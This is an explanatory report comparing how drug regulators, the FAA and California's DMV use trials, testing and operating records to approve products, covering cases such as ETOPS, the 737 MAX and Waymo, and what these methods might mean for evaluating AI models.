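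Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* gives the reasons for the withdrawals, which match the two weaknesses in the arithmetic. Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, and Zelnorm, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, raised FDA concerns about cardiovascular risk, which many patients have anyway. Raptiva, a psoriasis drug, raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection. The same research group had earlier found that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less.

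Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biologic drugs, drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline, and drugs with "accelerated approval". Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The drugs that the FDA reviewed fastest, in under 200 days, had fewer events. The researchers suggest that the evidence for some of those drugs was clearer.

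The 32% figure counts regulatory actions, which range from fairly minor to very serious, and does not measure how many patients were harmed. It may also be too low, since the FDA depends heavily on voluntary reports that are often late or incomplete. A later warning does not prove that the approval was a mistake, because a trial large enough to find every rare side effect would keep a useful drug from patients for years. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher, told KFF Health News that nobody knows what the right number of late discoveries is.

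Newer studies find the same general pattern. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) covered 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA took a later safety action on 23% of them, over a median of 12.1 years. The study examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened monitoring after approval had made a difference. Before the law took effect, 20.7% of new drugs had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance. Among drugs that had an action within five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is consistent with better monitoring, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that monitoring was the cause.

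In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (69%) had later safety actions, at a median of 2.2 years. This rate is not comparable with the figures above, because it includes ordinary new label warnings as well as boxed ones, and the study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with traditional approval. Only two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons. Of the 13 drugs for which the FDA had required follow-up studies with safety analyses, 12 had a later action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that closer study finds more harm, but the FDA may have required these analyses for drugs it already had suspicions about.

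Much of what is learned about a drug's serious risks after approval seems to emerge in the first few years. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that 14 of 37 cancer drugs gained a boxed warning after approval, but the number of boxed warnings did not change after the fifth year for 31 of the 37.

Regulators therefore expect evidence gathering to continue after approval. Of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one compulsory follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Meanwhile, the FDA has been approving drugs on less evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 on, new drugs were most often supported by a single study. In February 2026 the FDA made it the default policy to accept one well-controlled trial plus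 confirming evidence. Former officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the change, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

One good trial may be enough to show that a drug works but not that it is safe, because detecting a harm that affects one in a thousand patients takes a much larger group than detecting a benefit that many share. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance says that a company may need a larger, longer or additional trial for safety even when it has already proved the benefit.

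### Why the method works for drugs, and whether it would for AI

A drug is the same substance for the first volunteer and the millionth patient, so evidence from one phase still counts in the next. To protect this condition, the FDA can put a trial on hold if the product can't remain chemically stable throughout testing. Even a new dose of an approved drug may need more safety data. An AI developer could also freeze a model, but would have to give up improving it. A four-year Phase 3 trial would last longer than many generations of models, and its results would apply to a model that few people still used.

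A control group lets researchers separate the effect of a drug from everything else that happens to patients. Some people recover without treatment, and some have heart attacks that no drug caused. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so that apart from the treatment the groups differ only by chance. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The FDA sometimes accepts a comparison with earlier or untreated patients outside the trial, but warns that these comparisons often have a high potential for bias because the two groups may differ in other ways. An operating record without a control group has the same weakness. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, the reason may be that they drive on easier roads.

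AI developers that host their own models have an advantage here, because they can send a random half of their users to the new version and the rest to the old one, and get results within days. But this only shows whether the new version is better or worse than the old. The draft guidance describes the same problem in trials that test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one, where a positive result can mean that both drugs work or that neither does. To find out whether a model causes harm at all, researchers would need a comparison group without AI, which is hard to maintain when its members can open another chatbot or read what other people's chatbots have written.

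Drug trials also begin with a named disease and an outcome chosen in advance, such as survival. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, so controlled trials become practical only once someone picks a narrow one. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without the help of AI. In a 2025 trial, the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks. These trials measured common outcomes, such as cancers found and time spent, but catastrophic failures are too rare to measure this way.

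When the outcome that matters is too slow or too rare to measure directly, drug researchers may use a "surrogate endpoint", which is easier to measure and should predict that outcome. For example, tumour size can stand in for survival. The FDA wants scientific evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and the later safety problems of drugs with accelerated approval are a reason for caution. Koopman's safety indicators for cars are surrogates. A count of a chatbot's harmful answers is also a surrogate, because most harmful answers probably hurt nobody and a few might hurt many people.

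Finally, any harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, so a Phase 1 trial with 20 volunteers puts about 20 people at risk, all of whom have agreed to it. For most drugs, the number of people treated limits the damage, though there are exceptions, such as antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria.

Keeping a trial small limits the harm when that harm falls on the participants themselves. This is true of some uses of an AI model, as when someone follows bad advice about their own health or money. It isn't true when a user asks the model to help attack a company's computers, or when an agent with access to a payment system sends other people's money to the wrong place. In those cases, a trial with 20 users could harm thousands of people who never agreed to take part. Limiting what the model can do for each user would then contain the risk better than limiting the number of users.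 In a drug trial, this would be closer to limiting the dose than the number of patients.

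## When does aviation require service experience, and when do tests replace it?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, approves a new type of airliner based on analysis and tests, before it has carried any airline passengers. But for flights that take a twin-engine airliner far from any airport, the FAA long required an extensive record of airline use, which aviation calls "service experience". In 1995, it accepted tests instead for a new aircraft, the Boeing 777.

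### How a design gets its certificate

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first describes the aircraft to the FAA and applies for a certificate. The FAA then decides which rules the design must meet and writes extra rules, called special conditions, for any feature too new for existing rules to cover. Next, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by analysis, simulation, inspection or test, and the FAA has to agree. The agency also audits the factory.

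In the test phase, inspectors check that the prototypes match the design. The manufacturer tests them on the ground and in the air and corrects any faults. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. A separate production certificate then lets the manufacturer build the aircraft in quantity.

Some of the test flying imitates ordinary use. Under 14 CFR 21.35, a US aviation rule, these "function and reliability" flights must last at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The flights must give "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft works reliably, not technical certainty, according to training material from the repair station trade association ARSA (2025). European guidance, quoted by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2023), calls for at least 150 of the 300 hours to be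 flown on one aircraft in its production configuration. The crew should fly it on a continuous schedule, from a range of airfields and in varied conditions, much as an airline would. The manufacturer must stop test flights if its pilot is unwilling to make them, or if it finds a fault that would make further flying pointless or too dangerous (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

### Three hundred hours and one in a billion

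Littlewood and Strigini started from the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which applies separately to each type of system failure that could destroy a large airliner. Regulators derived this limit from a time when airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

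By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 100 hours. A fault that destroyed an aircraft once every 10,000 hours on average would have a 97% chance of not appearing in those 300 hours. The manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate the target directly.

Engineers instead reach the target by multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Pumps and valves fail often enough for their makers to measure the rates. Independence is harder to check, since one fire or careless mechanic could disable both systems.

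Software doesn't fit into this calculation, because two copies of a program contain the same faults and will fail on the same input. Regulators instead rely mainly on DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst outcome a failure could cause. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and its developer must meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26 objectives and Level E has none. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test the code against the requirements. At Level A, the tests must also exercise every decision in the program and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

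Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate for the software, and the standard warns engineers against treating a software level as one. Regulators accept that developing software this carefully makes dangerous faults unlikely, although nobody has measured how unlikely.

Under DO-178C, a developer who wants to use existing software that lacks some of the required evidence can ask for credit for its operating history, or "product service history". The developer must show that the record is long enough and relevant to the new use, that users reported problems reliably, and that someone tracked which version was running. The error rate and the effects of any modifications also count. The regulator decides how much credit to give. A navigation program that has run unchanged for years in similar aircraft is a good candidate. A program that had frequent updates, or whose users had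 no good way to report faults, is much harder to get credit for. Even a good record usually fills gaps in the other evidence and seldom replaces all of it.

### ETOPS and the 250,000 engine-hours

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other can carry the aircraft to an airport. The second engine could also fail on the way, and that risk grows with the distance. For decades the FAA required such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. This ruled out direct routes across most oceans.

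The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency relaxed the limit. In 1977, the FAA allowed some flights over the Caribbean to go 75 minutes from an airport. In 1985, when airlines wanted to fly two-engine airplanes between the United States and Europe, it issued guidance for 120 minutes. It issued guidance for 180 minutes in 1988. Flights beyond the old limit became known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

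Approval depended on two operating histories. The first was for the combination of aircraft and engine, which was supposed to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours in worldwide airline service. A twin logs two engine-hours per flight hour, so 50 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about eight months. The FAA could accept fewer hours given other good evidence. For 120-minute flights, the engines could have about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours if the manufacturer had identified repairs that would reduce the rate to 0.02. For 180-minute flights, the rate had to be 0.02, or one shutdown every 50,000 engine-hours.

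The airline also needed 12 months of experience with the aircraft and engine before it could make 120-minute flights, and 12 months of 120-minute flights before it could make 180-minute flights. This was because an inexperienced maintenance crew might make a reliable engine unreliable.

The 250,000 engine-hours are enough to measure the engine shutdown rate, which the rule was meant to limit. Engines that just met the 180-minute target would be expected to have five shutdowns in that time, while engines five times worse would have about 25. Shutdowns are serious but rarely hurt anybody, so a fleet can build up a record of them without also building up crashes.

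Multiplying probabilities, as for hydraulic systems, gives the crash risk from engine shutdowns. At the target shutdown rate, an aircraft has about a 4 in 100,000 chance per hour of losing one engine, and the other then has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both engines about once in 400 million flight hours, which is close to the usual standard for catastrophic failures.

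But both engines can also fail for the same reason. In 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat A330 over the Atlantic, and the pilots glided it to the Azores. Because of this kind of risk, ETOPS included many requirements besides service hours. They covered fuel planning, fire suppression, backup electrical power, and special maintenance procedures meant to keep a mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines.

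The FAA also examined the cause of each shutdown in the record and generally required a remedy, so approval didn't depend on the shutdown rate alone. After approval, it continued to monitor the worldwide rate and could withdraw approval if the rate rose too far. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half.

### The 777, approved on tests

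Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 777 in June 1990 and asked for permission to fly routes up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport from the first day of service. The existing method required service experience, which a new aircraft could not have, so the FAA wrote a substitute, *Special Conditions* (1994).

Earlier engine installations only had to fail safely, meaning the aircraft could keep flying after losing an engine. Boeing now had to design the 777 to prevent engine shutdowns. It also had to review the problems that had caused shutdowns or diversions on its earlier aircraft, explain how the new design avoided each one, and test the remedies.

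One engine of each type had to run for 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, with its housing and attached equipment in place. FlightGlobal described the Rolls-Royce version of this test as equal to almost four years of airline service. Then an aircraft with each type of engine had to make at least 1,000 simulated airline flights. At least 500 of these had to use the engine from the ground test or another heavily used one, so that a worn engine was also exposed to high-altitude conditions. Norris reported that the programme included 90 simulated airline flights by United, the first customer, and a three-hour flight on one engine.

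The FAA chose 3,000 flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off, flight and landing) because, on the twin-engine aircraft it had already approved for ETOPS, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared by then. A board of FAA specialists reviewed the failures that occurred during the test flights. The failures had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft already making 180-minute flights. Before approval, Boeing had to fix any problem that threatened the safety of such flights.

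Seven commenters responded to the proposal, and two opposed approval without any airline service. One of the two was willing to allow 120-minute flights immediately, but wanted 20,000 engine-hours in service before 180-minute flights for an engine derived from an earlier one, and 50,000 for an engine with new technology. A third commenter objected that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180-minute flights when it entered service.

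The FAA answered the third objection with the example of the Airbus A320. Four months after the aircraft entered service, its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit, but the fleet was so small that a single shutdown produced this figure. There were only two shutdowns in the first two years, and after 16 months the rate was below 0.02 and stayed there. The FAA concluded that the A320 had been reliable all along. That conclusion is fair, but the agency needed two years of airline service to reach it, and the objectors wanted such a record before approval.

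The critics also said that the tests were too short to measure reliability. The FAA agreed, and therefore set no numerical shutdown rate for them. FlightGlobal reported that the 1,000 flights of the version with General Electric engines would take about 130 days. Even if the aircraft had flown nonstop, its two engines would have run for a total of only about 6,200 hours. Engines with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have had at least a 29% chance of completing the tests without a shutdown.

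It argued instead that most unreliability came from basic errors in design or manufacture rather than random breakdowns. Engineers can reproduce the problems these errors cause repeatedly by creating the right conditions. Aircraft with few design problems in tests had generally had few in service too. Testing could therefore find most of the causes of shutdowns, although it couldn't measure how often shutdowns would occur.

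Boeing had to keep collecting evidence after approval. For the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service, it had to report relevant problems promptly and keep a test engine that had seen more use than any engine in the fleet, so that wear would probably cause trouble on the ground first. The old method required the same number of engine-hours before approval, but this fleet accumulated them while already carrying passengers far out over the ocean.

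The 777 entered service on 7 June 1995. According to Norris and Kingsley-Jones, only the version with Pratt & Whitney engines had its 180-minute approval by then. More than 40% of that version's flights in its first year were under ETOPS rules, and its engines had no in-flight shutdowns. The General Electric version was due for approval in December 1995 but did not begin its 1,000 flights until the following March. Each engine needed its own tests even though the airframe was largely the same. Aviation Week's *Boeing Marks 1-Millionth 777 Etops Flight* reported Boeing's estimate that the 777 had made about a million ETOPS flights by 2007.

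The substitution was reasonable because the tests were based on operating history. A decade of ETOPS flights by other aircraft had shown which failures to look for and provided evidence that 3,000 cycles would reveal most of them. Jet engines also fail in similar ways from one design to the next. To replace a period of use with tests, an AI developer would need similar evidence about how soon a model's dangerous faults appear. Faults that depend on what users think to ask may not appear within any predictable amount of use.

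The FAA's *Appendix K* now sets out three routes for manufacturers of twin-engine aircraft: 250,000 engine-hours of service experience, a test programme developed from the 777's, or a combination of at least 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the tests. The target is stricter for diversions longer than 180 minutes, at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

### The 737 MAX, approved as a change

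A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate. It must show that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, meet current rules, but the rest of the aircraft can often meet older rules. Boeing used this process for the 737 MAX. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, the MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017.

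The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, mounted farther forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose very high, the engines tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which then moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as first planned.

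MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. It could do so repeatedly, because it reset after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had removed references to the system from the pilots' manual, so most crews didn't know it existed.

Airlines began flying passengers on the MAX in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, after 17 months of service, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

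Judging by deliveries and schedules, the 737 MAX fleet had made very roughly 200,000 flights before the first crash and 400,000 before the second. By the rule of three, 200,000 flights without a crash rule out only rates above one in about 67,000, while modern airliners have fewer than one fatal crash per million flights. Requiring a year of limited service without a crash would not have stopped the MAX, though a rule that required somebody to act quickly on lesser events might have had a better chance of doing so. The day before the first crash, MCAS misfired on the same Lion Air aircraft, and another crew managed to land it. The airline put it back into service the next morning.

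The FAA responded to the first MAX crash with an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that told pilots how to react. FlightGlobal reported that the agency finished an analysis of the remaining danger on 3 December and found that, without a correction, the fault could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The estimate assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA let the MAX continue to fly. FAA head Steve Dickson later defended this decision in Congress, saying the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America.

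Even the estimate of 15 crashes was probably far too low. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for about 30 years, the estimate implied one crash per 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were in service in early 2019, so the chance of a crash between the analysis and 10 March would have been only about 1%. A wrong assumption about the pilots is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. A National Academies of Sciences panel later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* notes that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

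Half a century of flights by earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts that the MAX kept, such as much of the airframe, but no evidence about MCAS, which earlier 737s did not have. It was misleading evidence about how pilots would respond if MCAS misfired. Boeing assumed that they would recognise a misfire as a "runaway stabilizer", a known fault in which the tail keeps moving, and use the checklist that 737 crews had memorised for it. But MCAS repeatedly stopped and started while the bad sensor set off other warnings, so the pilots' past success with the familiar fault did not show how they would handle this one.

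The House report also blames production pressure and weak oversight. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the committee found that Boeing withheld crucial information, that Boeing employees carried out checks on the FAA's behalf, and that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and the committee staff replied that the rules must then be at fault. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

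### Models that stay fixed and models that keep learning

DO-178C assumes a programmer has written each piece of code for a reason. Nobody writes the weights of a neural network, so developers cannot trace a requirement to a weight. Test coverage also becomes meaningless, because almost any input exercises the whole network and a single test can reach 100%. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on machine learning, says developers cannot rely on traditional design assurance for such systems. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

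The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which the designer trains and fixes before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. According to the FAA passage that Urban Air Mobility News quotes, a developer can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation. This fits the type certificate, because the aircraft enters service with the same model the developer tested. A retrained model would be a change to the design.

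Service experience does not suit AI that keeps learning in operation, since the model could be different by its hundredth flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that such systems may adapt in ways that make them perform worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile". The roadmap calls for separate assurance methods for learning AI and for AI that is fixed after training.

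A chatbot whose weights stay the same between releases is learned AI by this definition, but the FAA's distinction doesn't determine how much testing each new version needs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) early guidance on machine learning also covered only models that the developer had frozen before approval. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in how people use them. It asks for control over which version is in use, and for monitoring after release to detect worsening performance, unexpected behaviour and data that have drifted from the training data. It wants more evidence where the risk is higher and where people rely more on the system.

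In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published a draft that would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Developers can use reinforcement learning only in training and freeze the model before it enters service. Comments were due by 12 August. A separate EASA proposal, from November 2025, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation under the European Union's AI Act.

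Industry has been slow to agree on a method. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing guidelines on systems that contain machine learning. An American research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

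For now, the FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where a failure would do the least harm. It suggests experimental aircraft and small drones, which need less assurance than scheduled passenger flights. Developers could learn from these flights how AI systems fail, as the makers of the 777 learned from earlier twin-engine jets. This will help with passenger aircraft only if the later systems fail in similar ways.

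## How do California's mileage rules for driverless cars work?

California requires both a minimum mileage and a safety case. The mileage minimum resembles the engine-hours that the FAA required for twin-engine airliners. The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 cover heavy trucks for the first time. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 of the state's regulations governs testing. A second *Order to Adopt*, for Article 3.8, governs "deployment", meaning use of public roads outside a testing programme.

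### From a safety driver to an empty seat

Before testing on public roads, a company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that imitate the places where they will drive, and judge them safe enough to drive there. It also needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It can then apply for the first of three permits.

The first permit allows testing with a trained safety driver. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them. After 50,000 miles in autonomous mode, the company can apply to test without a driver, and after another 50,000 miles it can apply for a deployment permit. A car designed to need a person in the driver's seat skips the driverless phase. Companies that run robotaxis must also meet requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

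The minimums depend on the type of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Miles without a driver | Miles to amend a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (top speed of 20 to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy (over 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Miles driven outside California count only for heavy vehicles, up to 400,000 in each phase and 200,000 for an amendment. The company must file the same reports for those miles as for Californian ones, and the conditions must be the same or "comparable". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that comparable conditions share features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. The department decides case by case whether conditions are similar enough, and it has no formula for discounting out-of-state miles.

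A company must spread its miles "throughout" the conditions in which it intends to operate, but the rules set no minimum for any type of road or weather. A company could therefore drive most of its miles on the easiest roads in its area. The rules also count miles for the company as a whole, so they can come from many cars running several versions of the software.

The 50,000-mile minimum is small for an established company. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies with testing permits together drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, or about 50,000 miles every two days.

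Even during driverless miles, a remote assistant may advise a car that meets a situation it can't handle, and a remote driver may steer it. The record of those miles therefore reflects the car and its support staff together, just as the earlier record reflects the car and its safety driver. If a company later runs many more cars per assistant, the record will be a less reliable guide to how the cars perform.

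### What the company has to report

A company applying to test driverless cars reports its total miles and the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. When it applies to deploy the cars, it reports miles, collisions, hard braking and "immobilizations", which are incidents where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it. For each immobilization, the company reports details including how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

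The rules define hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking that hard can be the right response to a child running into the road. The company therefore has to report what the system identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object", which may point to a false alarm. An earlier draft would also have required the company to explain what caused each event and how the company responded, but the department dropped this because it would have taken too much manual work.

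The old rules required companies to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the car left autonomous mode. Many of these were routine or precautionary, so a company with cautious safety drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. The California DMV accepted the industry's argument that the count had little to do with safety. Companies now report only when the safety driver took over because a system failure kept the car from driving reliably.

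This probably removes a lot of noise, but it also leaves more to the company's judgement. Suppose a safety driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading into a closed lane. If a sensor has broken, the company clearly has to report it. If every part worked but the software made a bad choice, the company must decide whether that was a "malfunction". Under the old rules, it would have had to report both cases.

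Each application must also describe the company's safety case. The description must cover hardware and software faults, hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, the particular risks of AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The rules list 14 elements, such as how the company tests for unsafe situations, including ones nobody has identified yet, and how remote assistants communicate with the cars. The company must describe its evidence but does not have to submit all of it. The department may consult outside experts.

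This goes some way towards what Koopman wanted, and the braking reports can serve as safety performance indicators for checking the argument.

To get a permit, a company that has completed the miles must also satisfy the department that its car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define this phrase, which leaves the department a lot of discretion.

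### Which changes need more miles?

A company with a deployment permit must apply to amend it before making any of these seven changes:

- operating in a new geographic area
- using a new type of road
- changing the days or hours of operation
- adding a new make or model of vehicle
- raising the top speed by more than 15 mph
- changing the level of automation
- lifting a restriction in the permit, such as one on driving in bad weather

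The company must submit an updated safety case and drive the additional miles, with or without a safety driver. It cannot deploy the change until the department approves it. The testing rules have nearly the same list for driverless test permits, but they require a safety driver for the additional miles.

The list treats very different changes alike. A company needs 25,000 miles whether it wants to run its light vehicles an hour later at night or start running them in another city. The rules do not specify how many of those miles must be at the new hour or in the new city.

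The list doesn't include new software, so a company could retrain the system that recognises pedestrians and install the new version in every car without applying for an amendment, as long as the update didn't also involve one of the seven changes.

Several other provisions cover software without requiring approval of each version. Companies must list the software version of each test vehicle. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says this will help the department track risks by version. After an incident, the department can ask which version the car was running. It can also immediately suspend a deployment permit if the cars have autonomous functions that the company did not disclose in its application. This would cover an update that added such a function, but probably not one that changed how well an existing function worked.

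A company must certify that it will update the driving system when necessary for safety and when traffic laws change. If customers own the cars, the company must not let the system drive on public roads until the owners have installed the available updates. The company must have "fully validated" those updates, and the safety case may describe how it tests new software. The state therefore reviews a company's process for making updates and leaves the review of individual updates to the company.

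The department's draft rules would have supervised companies more closely by requiring them to submit a modified safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core elements. Commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. The department removed the requirement, so it now sees the safety case only when a company submits an application or the department requests it.

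There are good reasons not to require 25,000 miles for every update. A company that found a dangerous fault would have to either leave it in place while it drove the miles or take its cars off the road. It might also save up many small improvements for one large release, which would be harder to check. But without any rule for major updates, a company can deploy a substantially different driving system under a permit it earned with the old one. The rules do not address the statistical question of how much of the old record still counts.

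### Sanctions short of a ban

If a problem does not justify suspending or revoking a permit, the department can restrict how many cars a company runs and when, where, and in what conditions they drive. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car again. Companies worked under these same limits earlier, so the department can return part of a company's service to an earlier stage without changing the rest.

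It normally has to give 30 days' notice before restricting a deployment permit. It can act at once if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. An open federal recall of the driving system also allows immediate suspension, but only for the affected vehicles.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The rules set no number of miles for this, though the department could insist on a new driving record before lifting the restriction. A company that wants to extend its hours must build a new record, but one whose cars have just proved dangerous may not have to.

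Sanctions work only if the department finds out about problems. After deployment, companies report miles, collisions and immobilizations, but Article 3.8 does not require them to keep reporting hard braking. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The department can also demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public. Police notices and public reports matter because many dangerous mistakes don't cause a crash or leave a car stranded.

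### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has a driving record that is a good test of how much a very long record can establish. It doesn't test the new minimums, because Waymo already ran a commercial service before the 2026 rules. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 2,700 times the 100,000 miles that a new company needs to deploy a driverless car in California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis.

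The comparison depends on what "comparable" means. In its earlier published analyses, Waymo estimated the human crash rate from police reports in the cities where it operates. It adjusted the rate for the roads its cars use and for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. These adjustments are necessary but can be inaccurate, and Waymo has an obvious interest in the result.

Still, chance cannot explain a difference this large. At ordinary American rates, human drivers would have well over a hundred injury crashes in 270 million miles. The adjustments would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to eliminate an 82% reduction. The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the roads where the cars have mostly driven.

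Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths. The distance is close to the 275 million miles that would show a death rate no higher than the human average, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. The record also combines many versions of Waymo's software.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

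The injury statistics could not have revealed this problem in advance. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody adds no injury crash to the record, and its miles count as successful. The same event would have been very serious if workers had been in the lane.

Freeway closures also make up a small part of all driving, so poor performance in them would hardly affect an average over 270 million miles. If a car wrongly entered a closure once in every 10 million miles of freeway driving, a company that drove 25,000 miles to add freeways to its permit would have only a one in 400 chance of seeing it happen.

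Several cars made the mistake. Cars running the same program tend to fail in the same situation, as copies of an aircraft's software do, so a fleet can have a very low average failure rate and still fail many times in one place on one night.

The freeway ban shows why restrictions can be better than an all-or-nothing permit. The incident was evidence about how the cars handle closures and freeways, and did little to undermine their record on city streets. Taking every Waymo car off the road would have shifted many of their trips to human drivers, who, by Waymo's figures, injure more people.

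### Is a small minimum worth having?

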